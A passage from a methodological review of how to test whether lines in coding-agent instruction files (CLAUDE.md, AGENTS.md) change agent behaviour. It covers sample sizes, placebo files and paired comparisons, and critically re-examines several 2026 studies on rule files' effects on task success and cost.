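Testing is more worthwhile for popular lines because many people share the benefit. If 1,000 projects use the same line, a test that is worth 0.475 minutes a month to one of them is worth nearly eight hours a month to all of them, and they would recover an hour spent testing in about four days. The result might not hold for every project or model, but the people who maintain shared templates still have much better reason to test their lines than the developers who copy them.

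## How to test whether an instruction does anything

To test a line, a developer needs sessions without it, which ordinary work doesn't provide. Anthropic's best-practices page for Claude Code advises developers to ask whether removing a line would lead to mistakes, and to test changes by observing whether the agent's behaviour shifts. But behaviour also shifts by chance, so watching for a change isn't enough. Hashimoto (2023), in *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting*, used "blind prompting" to mean crude trial and error with little or no testing.

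### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the online shop's team wants to know whether "Run `make test-fast` before you finish" does anything. They would go through these steps:

1. Name the behaviour the line should change and decide how to count it. Here, the command either appears in the agent's log before its final message or doesn't.
2. Choose tasks where the line could matter, and measure how often the behaviour occurs without it.
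3. Run the same tasks with and without the line, each time in a new session and from a clean copy of the project.
4. Repeat every task several times in each arm. (An arm is one side of the comparison.)
5. Compare the arms in pairs, task by task, so that a hard task counts equally for both.
6. Keep the model, the tool's version and the settings the same throughout.
7. Add an arm with a placebo file, whose content is random, shuffled or irrelevant.

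The first step is harder for lines like "Write clean, maintainable code", which name no particular behaviour. The team has to pick a substitute, such as the number of changes a reviewer asks for, and should do so before seeing any results, or it may choose whichever measure happened to improve. For *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a test of a coding skill inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper, the researchers put their predictions in public version control before they collected data.

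The test can end early if the agent already does what you want without the instruction. For example, if it runs `make test-fast` in all 20 sessions without being told to, adding the instruction can barely raise that rate.

For a rare mistake, the choice of tasks matters most. If the agent edits `generated/` in one ordinary session out of fifty, the team would need about 400 runs per arm to show reliably that line 7 prevents it. They could instead use a task that makes the mistake more likely, such as correcting a typo in a generated page. If half the runs without the line end in a forbidden edit and none of the runs with it do, about a dozen runs per arm are enough. The result then applies to tasks of this kind, which are the ones line 7 is for.

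Testing an instruction on too narrow a range of tasks can also hide the harm it does. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

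A clean copy matters because one run can leave traces that affect the next, such as edited files or notes that the tool keeps between sessions. The developer's personal instruction file may also contain the line being tested. Agent Skills, a site that documents the format for skills, recommends starting every run with a fresh context and using the same prompt and input files on both sides of the comparison.

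The team should run both arms during the same period rather than compare new runs with old records. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) simulated comparisons with old records in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*. The skill did nothing, but the model had improved since the runs without it. With each statistical test they tried, the useless skill passed in 65% to 99% of cases. They conclude that running the arms together matters more than the choice of test.

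Tools can change in ways that are easy to miss. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April. An overlapping bug made the agent lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. A developer who added a line in early March and compared the next few weeks with February would have been measuring these changes too. Computing resources can also affect results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the setups with the most and the least resources was six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents.

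Developers can't avoid repeating tests by turning off a model's randomness. Many models have a temperature setting, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six combinations of model and temperature in two agent programs, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and zero temperature did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

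### Adherence and the instruction effect

Once the runs are complete, the team can subtract the rate of the behaviour without the line from the rate with it to get the instruction effect. Adherence is the rate with the line alone, so the two measures can rank lines in opposite orders, as in these invented results:

| Line | Adherence | Rate without the line | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
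| Store amounts of money as whole cents | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Use `print()` for progress messages | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| Start commit messages with the ticket number | 45% | 0% | 45 points |

The agent follows the first line almost perfectly, but probably because it copies the existing code. It ignores the third line more than half the time, but it writes ticket numbers only because of that line. A team that kept only the lines the agent usually follows would keep the first and might delete the third.

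The second line has the largest effect but is out of date. The instruction effect shows whether a line changes behaviour, but the team still has to decide whether the change is an improvement. For lines meant to make the agent's work more correct, the team can use task success as the outcome.

Agent Skills recommends removing or replacing any test check that passes both with and without the skill, because such checks raise the skill's score without showing that the skill helped.

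### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent completes a task correctly in 60% of runs, and adding a new line to its instructions makes no difference. The team runs the task five times with the line and five times without. The two sets of runs tie in about 25% of such tests, and each set has more successes than the other in about 37%. In about 17% of tests, the runs with the line have at least two more successes, which looks like a gain of 40 percentage points or more.

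With 50 runs per arm, the useless line would still come out ahead about 46% of the time, because exact ties become rarer. But its lead would usually be smaller, since the standard deviation of the gap between the arms falls from 31 points with five runs each to about 10 points with 50. The team therefore has to check whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

The number of runs needed in each arm, n, depends mostly on the size of the effect:

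n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the line and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 reflects the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm if the line does nothing and an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 60% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 runs with the line and as many without it. A slightly more precise version gives 356 each, or 712 runs in total.

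| Rate without the line | Rate with the line | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% | 70% | about 356 |
| 60% | 80% | about 82 |
| 60% | 90% | about 32 |
| 50% | 0% | about 12 |
| 0% | 100% | 4 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The last two rows come from exact calculations because the formula is unreliable for so few runs. In the last row, the behaviour appears in all four runs with the line and in none of the four without it. If the line did nothing, this would be just one of 70 equally likely ways for the four runs showing the behaviour to fall among the eight, so chance would rarely produce it.

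A developer can test whether an agent uses its instruction file by asking in the file for something the agent never does by itself, such as a distinctive comment at the start of each function. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used a comment that appeared in none of the 1,669 functions that agents wrote without the instruction. A few runs are then enough to show that the agent uses the file, but not that it will follow a more difficult instruction.

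Instructions that supply facts the model can't find on its own can have equally clear effects. Chettupalli and Dingari tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on tasks about access logs that followed two house conventions, which nobody could infer without documentation. The model passed all 28 tasks with a skill that explained the conventions and none without it.

The figure of 356 assumes independent runs. Pairing the runs, so that both arms contain the same tasks, can reduce it by mostly cancelling out the large differences in difficulty between tasks. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, 137 pairs were enough to detect a ten-point gain with about 80% power. Part of the reduction came from testing only for improvement and not for harm.

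The runs should also cover several tasks, because a line in an instruction file applies to many kinds of work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each of its setups 52 times on a single task. This measures variation on that task very well, but 356 runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks.

A developer who checks the score after every pair of runs, and stops as soon as the line seems to help, is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated this with an ordinary test that a useless skill should pass 5% of the time. When they repeated the test after each new result, useless skills passed in 20% to 34.5% of cases. Special sequential tests allow early stopping, but a developer who isn't using one should choose the number of runs in advance and keep to it.

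Trying new wordings until one passes can also make a useless instruction look effective. Even with a valid sequential test, a useless skill that its author submitted up to 20 times passed at least once in 42.4% of the simulations. Someone who tests 20 versions of a line and keeps the winner should test that version again on new runs.

### What a placebo file can rule out

Adding an instruction file makes the prompt longer, and in Claude Code it also adds a preamble with an instruction to follow the file exactly. Either could affect the agent regardless of what the file contains. To separate these effects, a team can run the agent with no file, with a placebo file of irrelevant text of similar length, and with the real file. The difference between the placebo and no-file results measures the effect of having a file, and the difference between the real-file and placebo results measures the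 effect of its content. To test one line in an existing file, the team can replace it with an irrelevant line of similar length.

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* compared a skill with a placebo text of the same length. In one part of the study, the skill scored 1.2 points below the placebo. In another, with a very small model, it scored 2.4 points above the placebo, less than the five points set in advance as evidence that the content helped. Without the placebo, any gain over a plain prompt could have been mistaken for a benefit of the skill's particular advice.

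The idea that irrelevant text can work as well as real instructions is older than coding agents. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether language models could tell if one sentence followed from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the sentence pairs. Some asked the right question, some asked a misleading one such as whether the text was sports news, and others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. In most of the experiments, the models received between 4 and 256 solved examples, and they learned just as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper instructions.

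The templates' content still mattered somewhat. Every model did worse with at least one kind of misleading template than with proper instructions, and templates with no added words usually did much worse. The models could also learn the task from the examples. Without examples, T0++, the model trained on the widest range of instructions, did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind. The study is a good reason to include a placebo, but it doesn't reliably show how current coding agents will respond to one, because they have had far more training in following instructions.

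A placebo can itself improve results. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a published skill on the Associated Press's style rules against a placebo, general advice on news writing that stated none of the rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed nine of 44 tasks with the placebo and one without it. The researchers think the advice led the model to apply newsroom conventions it had already learned. In another experiment, they wrote a skill with deliberately bad shortcuts for mathematics, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 5.7 points higher with it over 600 questions. That gain wasn't large enough to count as established, but a plausible reason for it is that the model reached its length limit in 35% of answers without the skill and only 1% with it.

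A placebo instruction can be too similar to the instruction being tested if both are on the same subject, even when the placebo's advice is irrelevant. A team that gets a surprising result from a placebo could add a second one on an unrelated subject, such as caring for houseplants.

### A full case: seven kinds of rule file

*Guardrails Beat Guidance*, which reports the count of 25,532 rules, also contains the most detailed experiments on what such rules do. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the project's `CLAUDE.md` before each run and kept the agent, model, prompt and tools the same.

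To save money, they looked for tasks on which rules could make a difference. They ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice. In the first experiment, the agent attempted each of these tasks once without rules and once with each of seven kinds of file:

| Rules in the file | Tasks solved (of 58) | Share | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | p-value |
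|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Random: three community files drawn by chance | 37 | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated: written by the researchers as best practice | 37 | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular: community files with the most stars | 35 | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| Mismatched: for another kind of programming | 34 | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| Matched: for the same kind of programming | 33 | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
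| Shuffled: the popular rules with sentences reordered | 33 | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| Native: `CLAUDE.md` files in their original format | 33 | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

The gained and lost columns show the paired comparison. With the random rules, the agent solved 12 tasks it had failed without rules and failed four it had solved. The other 42 tasks came out the same both times, so they don't favour either condition. If the rules had no effect, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would then occur 7.7% of the time, which gives the p-value of 0.077. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of the seven comparisons met that threshold.

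Zhang and colleagues concluded that rules help and that their content matters much less than their presence. They suggest that a rule file makes the agent work more carefully, an effect they call context priming.

### Does the headline hold up?

The evidence for the first conclusion is that all seven files did better than no rules. If each file were equally likely to do better or worse, all seven would do better only one time in 128, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.008. But that calculation is valid only if the seven results are independent, and all seven comparisons use the same single run without rules. If that run went badly by chance, every file would look good by comparison.

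A fairer calculation treats the experiment as eight runs of the same 58 tasks. If rules made no difference, each run would be equally likely to come last, so the run without rules would come last about one time in eight. It came last by four tasks, which is a little less likely. But the paper's test of all eight conditions gave a p-value of 0.697, so differences this large would be common even if rules had no effect.

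The second experiment gives another reason for doubt. It tested files with 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 rules on 58 tasks, and the agent solved 60.3% of them without rules. Two of the seven files in the first experiment did better than that, one did equally well and four did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two baselines to variation between runs. They describe 60.3% as an average of three runs, but they report a total of 19 conditions, which leaves only one run without rules if each of the six other counts had three. If there was only one, the two baselines are equally good estimates.

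The task selection makes a rate above 50% plausible. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of entering the sample, which requires one or two successes in three attempts. In pilot runs, the agent solved 47% of tasks on every attempt and 27% on none. Easy tasks therefore probably entered the sample more often than hard ones, and the agent would do better on them the next time.

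These results are compatible with rule files helping somewhat or having no effect. McMillan also cites an ETH Zurich study in which instruction files tended to lower task success, so other experiments don't settle the question in favour of rules.

The conclusion about content is weak for a different reason. Agents solved 37 tasks with random rules and 37 with curated rules, but equal scores from one run each don't show that the two work equally well. Zhang and colleagues say their tests could detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of ten points for the curated rules. The comparison files were also not very good placebos. Three random community files probably contain some sensible advice about programming, and a list of rules is still readable when its sentences are shuffled. The researchers suggest a sharper test, which would compare full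 files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices".

Across the second experiment, average success stayed between 59% and 67%, with 66.7% for 50 rules. The researchers therefore advise against aggressive pruning. The result is some evidence that adding up to 50 rules doesn't cause a large loss, but it is little evidence about small losses. Success rates for files with a single rule differed by up to 17 points depending on which rule the researchers had drawn. They ran each of these files only once per task, so the difference could come from the rules or from chance.

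### Do prohibitions help and directives harm?

The paper's title comes from its fourth experiment. Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 rules, ran the agent with all of them on 35 tasks, and then removed one rule at a time. With the full set, the agent solved 23 tasks, or 65.7%. They counted a rule as helpful if the score fell by more than five points without it, and as harmful if the score rose by more than five points. One task is worth 2.9 points, so in practice a change of two tasks was enough. Seven rules met the standard:

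| Rule removed | Change in tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | −7 | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | −3 | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | −2 | 0.688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | +3 | 0.508 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | +4 | 0.289 |
| Read the existing test files | +5 | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | +5 | 0.180 |

All three helpful rules are prohibitions, and all four harmful ones tell the agent to do something. Only one of the 35 ways to choose three rules out of seven picks exactly the three prohibitions, which gives the pattern a p-value of 0.029.

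Only the rule against refactoring is significant by itself. If none of the 18 rules did anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be up to one in four. The researchers acknowledge that this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and they rely on the overall pattern instead.

The evidence for that pattern weakens at stricter thresholds. If a rule must change the score by at least seven points to count, six rules remain and the p-value rises to 0.067. At ten points, only four remain, one prohibition and three directives, and the p-value is 0.25. The pattern doesn't reverse, but too few rules remain to distinguish it from chance. A test that uses all 18 changes without a threshold gives a p-value of about 0.13. The set also contained only five prohibitions, and the other two had no noticeable effect.

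The 18 comparisons also share one run with the full set of rules, much as those in the first experiment shared one run without any. Elsewhere in the fourth experiment, the agent attempted the same 35 tasks five times without rules and solved 24 to 26 each time, more than the 23 it solved with all 18 rules. This doesn't fit the claim that rules help, though a gap of one to three tasks is too small to show that they harm.

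Other results in the paper don't support the advantage of prohibitions. The third experiment compared sets of ten rules, each set containing a single type, on the 58 tasks. Rules about tools and process, such as running the tests, scored highest at 63.8%. The safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions, scored 60.3%, a difference of two tasks. There were no significant differences between any of the types.

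In another part of the fourth experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied each of the 18 rules separately to 17 tasks that the agent had solved reliably before. The agent failed four tasks under each of three rules, the most for any rule. One of the three was the ban on new dependencies, which had looked helpful when the researchers removed it from the full set. But the agent also failed two of the 17 tasks when it retried them with no rules. If the rules had no effect and each task had a two-in-17 chance of failing, the agent would fail at least two tasks under about 11 of the 18 rules, and at least four tasks under two or three rules. It actually failed at least two tasks under 14 rules, and four under three rules. Zhang and colleagues caution against attributing these failures to the rules.

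They also tested five pairs of rules to see whether their effects add up. For three pairs, the combined effect was within ten points of the sum. In one of the other two, the first rule on its own seemed to lower the score by 17 points and the second by six, yet the agent did as well with both rules as with neither. One rule may have compensated for the other, but each score comes from a single run of 35 tasks, so the 17-point drop may be due to chance.

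The researchers call the pattern of prohibitions and directives "suggestive evidence" that others should try to replicate with other agents. They limit their claims to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and note that weaker models might depend more on guidance and that the benchmark rewards small, targeted fixes, which could favour rules against refactoring. They still recommend writing prohibitions and being wary of positive directives, which is more than these experiments can support.

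The rules differed in content as well as wording. All three helpful ones tell the agent to do less, which a positive instruction can also do. One of the 18 rules asked for "minimal, targeted changes", and the agent completed one fewer task without it. This test may have understated the rule's effect, because the prohibitions left in the file overlapped with it. To find out whether "do not" makes the difference, researchers would have to write the same instruction as a prohibition and as a positive instruction, then test each version without the overlapping rules.

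They could also count the unrelated refactorings that the rule is meant to prevent. An unrelated refactoring affects the pass rate only if it breaks a test or distracts the agent from the fix, but it always appears in the diff. If agents often refactor unrelated code without the rule, a few dozen runs might be enough to show whether the rule stops them.

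## Whether instruction files improve results, and what they cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 438 programming tasks with and without an instruction file. McMillan cites this ETH Zurich study for the claim that instruction files tended to lower task success, but the current version of the paper no longer supports that claim.

### Four agents, with and without a file

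The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder, which the researchers ran locally. Each agent attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite once without an instruction file and once with a file it had generated using its tool's own command, such as `/init`.

Gloaguen and colleagues also wanted to test instruction files written by people, so they built 138 more tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that had such files. They started with 5,694 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. For each suitable one, a language model wrote a detailed task description and tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' solution. The researchers then inspected all the tasks and loosened the tests for 25 that required incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message.

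On the new tasks, each agent made one attempt with no file, one with a generated file and one with the developers' file. These are the shares of tasks resolved:

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

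Averaged over the four agents, generated files lowered the resolution rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. The resolution rate was about four points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this is one of four comparisons, and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The result gives a team some reason, though not a strong one, to prefer a file that people wrote over an unedited generated one.

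These numbers don't rule out a real benefit. Each rate in the table has a standard error of about four points. If we treat the rates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the developers' files runs from roughly −3 to +8 points. The agents attempted the same tasks in each condition, so a paired calculation would probably give a narrower range. Even so, the data would fit a gain of five points, which many teams would welcome.

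The first version of the paper, from February 2026, made the stronger claim in its abstract that instruction files tend to reduce success. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* reported that they "may often hinder AI coding agents". But that version's results supported the claim only for generated files, which reduced success by 3% on average, while the developers' own files increased it by 4%. The researchers have since dropped the claim.

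### Where the extra cost comes from

The results on cost are much clearer. Generated files raised the cost of running the model by 20% per task on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. All of these increases are statistically significant. The agents also took an average of two to four more steps per task, where a step is one action such as opening a file or running a command.

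Gloaguen and colleagues looked for the reason in the traces, the logs of the agents' actions. With an instruction file, agents ran more tests, searched the code more, and read and wrote more files. They also used the tools the file named. For example, agents used uv, which installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

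Those ratios probably exaggerate the instruction effect. A file is most likely to mention uv in a project that uses uv, and agents working on other projects would have had little reason to run it anyway. The better evidence is that agents used uv and the project-specific tools more with the file than without it on the same tasks. The files clearly changed what the agents did, so failure to follow instructions can't explain why success barely moved. (Tool use is a narrow measure of obedience, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* looks for it in real commits instead.)

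The agents also did more reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before it acts. With a generated file, GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite and 14% more on the new tasks, and with the developers' files it produced 20% more. GPT-5.1 mini produced 10% more with generated files but only 2% more with the developers'. These models adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the task, so the researchers suggest that extra requirements make a task harder. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a study consistent with this, in which adding structural constraints to a task, such as required layers, lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points.

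### Overviews that saved no steps

Many instruction files begin with an overview of the project, which is meant to help the agent find the right part of the code sooner. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did at least 95% of the files generated by every model except GPT-5.1 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before it first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution.

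For GPT-5.1 mini, the number rose. The model kept issuing commands to find and read the instruction file, sometimes more than once, even though the file's text was already in its prompt.

One explanation is that the tour repeats what the agent can find anyway. To test this, the researchers generated the files as before, then deleted all other documentation from each project, including example code, and ran every agent except Claude Code. The generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This small gain fits the distinction between facts an agent could find and facts it could not. Line 2 of the online shop's file, on where the API handlers are, would be more useful in a project with unhelpful folder names and no other documentation.

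The researchers also removed one part of the generated files at a time and ran GPT-5.2 again:

| Part removed | Success, new tasks | Success, SWE-bench Lite | Cost, new tasks | Cost, SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | −1.5 points | +3.4 points | −21% | −16% |
| Overview | −5.8 points | −0.2 points | −15% | −8% |
| Tools and set-up | −4.4 points | −0.7 points | +2% | −17% |

None of the changes in success is significant, though the drop of nearly six points without the overview is a reason not to dismiss overviews entirely. The savings from removing the testing part are significant on both sets of tasks. A team might still want to keep those test runs, because a developer who sees that the agent ran `make test-fast` has one less thing to do. The benchmark doesn't measure that benefit, since it checks the agent's work with its own hidden tests.

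Neither the length of a file nor the choice between Codex's and Claude Code's prompts for generating it visibly affected success or cost. Files generated by stronger models helped the two weaker agents slightly on one set of tasks and hurt them slightly on the other. Each task was run only once, so small differences could have gone undetected, as they could have in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where random and curated rules tied.

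### Agents that worked faster

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found what looks like the opposite. They took 124 merged pull requests from ten projects with an `AGENTS.md` file, restored each project to its state just before the change, and had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex redo the work both with and without the file. With the file, median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. Both differences are statistically significant.

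The researchers did not measure whether the code was correct, so their results do not contradict Gloaguen and colleagues' findings about success. They checked 50 of the tasks by hand, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the `AGENTS.md` format, warns against reading the figures as evidence of better code.

The two teams used different measures of cost. A typical run in Lulla and colleagues' experiment used about 40 times as many input tokens as output tokens, which are the ones the model generates. Median input rose by 3.4% with the file, a difference that could be due to chance. The post *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* sums up the experiment with "The agent got cheaper and faster." The evidence for "faster" is good, but the experiment did not measure the bill, and whether the agent got cheaper depends on the prices of input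 and output tokens.

Different measures can't account for the whole disagreement, though. In one study, GPT-5.2 did more reasoning, which counts as output, when it had a file, while in the other a coding version of the same model produced less output with one. Task size may explain part of this. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, while the solutions to Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks averaged 119 lines, and the longest had nearly 2,000. On a task that takes a minute and a half, finding the right command or folder is a large part of the work, so a file that supplies them could save a noticeable share of the time. On a longer task, the extra tests and searches that the file prompts might outweigh that saving.

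The two studies also used different files. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose file covered coding conventions, the project's structure and its purpose, while half of the other study's comparison used files that nobody had edited. Lulla and colleagues suspect that describing the structure reduced how much the agent had to explore. The other study's traces don't support that idea, and nobody has tried to resolve the disagreement by running both sets of tasks with the same agent and the same measures.

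A small test in *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) shows how easily a comparison based on single runs can mislead. Griffiths gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent two tasks in one project, with and without a twelve-line instruction file. In a single run per condition, the agent was 44% slower on the harder task when it had the file. Over five runs per condition, the median for that task was 9 to 10% better with the file. On the other task, the agent took 27% less time with the file and its changes were 26% smaller, which Griffiths attributes to a line about keeping changes within the scope of the request.

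Griffiths also noticed that two of the five runs without the file wasted time on the harder task, by exploring the project again or building a production version that nobody had asked for. None of the five runs with the file did this. But if the file made no difference, chance would put both wasteful runs in the group without it 22% of the time. The test appeared on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in the format's success, although Griffiths openly reports the misleading first result.

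### How large an effect could remain

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated every run three times and used two newer models. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks, and Codex ran with GPT-5.5 on the same 15 plus two more. All the tasks came from three Python projects. The agents worked under three conditions, with no instruction file, with the project's full `AGENTS.md`, or with a folder of project notes they could consult whenever they chose. For two of the projects, the notes were ten to eighteen times as long as `AGENTS.md`, so the two conditions differed in content as well as delivery.

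| Agent | No file | Full file | Notes on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The whole difference for Claude is one extra success in 45 runs. Khatri estimates that any effect is less than 10 points for Claude and less than 15 for Codex, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and recalculating the differences.

These limits are tighter than such a small study can support. On most tasks, an agent passed all its runs or failed all of them in every condition, so resampling the same 15 or 17 tasks produces little variation. A different set might include more tasks where a file could change the outcome. Khatri calls the limits descriptive, and ran simulations showing that a study with 17 tasks would miss a real 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would require 120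 to 200 tasks. An enormous benefit now looks unlikely, but this experiment is far too small to confirm or rule out the five-point gain that the ETH Zurich data allow.

Khatri attributes the lack of an effect to the kind of mistakes the agents made. In some of the failed runs, only one to four tests failed. In one of these, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. In another, it built all of a required optimization but introduced a bug. Khatri judged that these failures came from a lack of programming skill, and that more facts about the project would not have prevented them. When the agents retried two of these tasks, with three runs in each condition, the real `AGENTS.md` never got an agent to pass a task it had been failing.

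This is one person's reading of a few failures, and the projects' own files may have lacked the facts that mattered. But an instruction file can't supply skill, and as models improve, lack of skill may account for a larger share of the tasks they still fail.

One line in these files does seem to have helped. The file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The evidence is thin, because it covers only five tasks and Khatri looked for the effect after seeing the results. Codex showed no such time saving. But the effect is plausible, because an agent has no quick way to discover that a test suite is slow. Line 3 of the shop's file, which warns about plain `pytest`, is a similar instruction.

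Khatri also proposes a way to reconcile the earlier studies. On six of the 15 shared tasks, one agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, while the other's results were consistent. A study with Codex and a study with Claude could therefore find different effects on the same tasks. This is a good reason to select test tasks separately for each agent, but it doesn't explain why the earlier studies disagree, because Lulla and colleagues never measured success, and three of the four agents in the ETH Zurich study did not use Claude.

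### When the file is all the agent has

In these experiments the agent could always consult the project's code. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, removed it. They chose five small Python libraries and five kinds of content for an `AGENTS.md` file: an overview, descriptions of functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the library. For each library, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each wrote a file for all 31 combinations of one or more kinds of content. Each model then had to rebuild the library in a folder containing only that file, and the researchers ran the original library's tests on the result.

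Most of the 310 rebuilt libraries compiled, which for Python means little more than that the syntax was valid, but far fewer worked. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's libraries and none of Gemma 4's passed all the tests.

Files with more kinds of content did not reliably produce better results, and the best results came from files with one to three kinds. For GPT-5.4, files with rebuilding steps had the highest rate of complete success, at 16.25%, followed by files with testing information at 12.5%. Each kind of content appeared in 80 of the model's files, so the difference is only three libraries (13 versus 10), which is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

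The published percentages also imply a larger difference that the researchers don't discuss. Only five of the 80 libraries that GPT-5.4 rebuilt with implementation details passed every test, compared with about 15 of the 75 it rebuilt without them. Details about algorithms and design patterns may have got in the way, but the difference could also be luck, since each combination was run only once. The comparison is also imperfect because the files sometimes included kinds of content that the model had been told to leave out.

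Polandra and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding a library from a description is an unusual job, and the result is weak evidence about adding a feature to an existing shop. It does show how much a capable model loses when it has only such a file to rely on. In ordinary work, the code supplies most of what the agent needs and the file supplies only a small part.

### What passing tests leaves out

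Many developers replied that they don't write their files to help agents pass tests. In mustaphah's *Evaluating AGENTS.md* thread on Hacker News, one person who runs several agents on a shared codebase described the file as a record of the team's habits and decisions. Without it, they said, the agent completes the task but writes code like someone who joined the team yesterday. On this view, the extra exploration is worth paying for because undoing a change that used the wrong pattern costs more than the agent's additional work.

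Others in the thread thought that even a 4% gain, the figure in the first version, would be remarkable for a simple text file. One of the researchers agreed that a consistent gain of that size would be, but pointed out that Sonnet 4.5 had done worse with the developers' files. A developer quoted by InfoQ saw a different benefit, which experiments on agents would not measure. Writing the file had forced them to put into words things that were "previously just in your head", and new colleagues could read it too.

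The reply is reasonable, because tests measure only part of what makes code good. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) summarises studies which found that code that passes every test can still contain hidden bugs and security holes. The reply justifies measuring other qualities, but it doesn't show that instruction files improve them.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, come closest to measuring it. They used existing data on open-source projects before and after agents began to contribute, and divided the projects by whether they contained any configuration for AI tools, such as instruction files, coding standards or architecture documents. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, the changes after adoption were:

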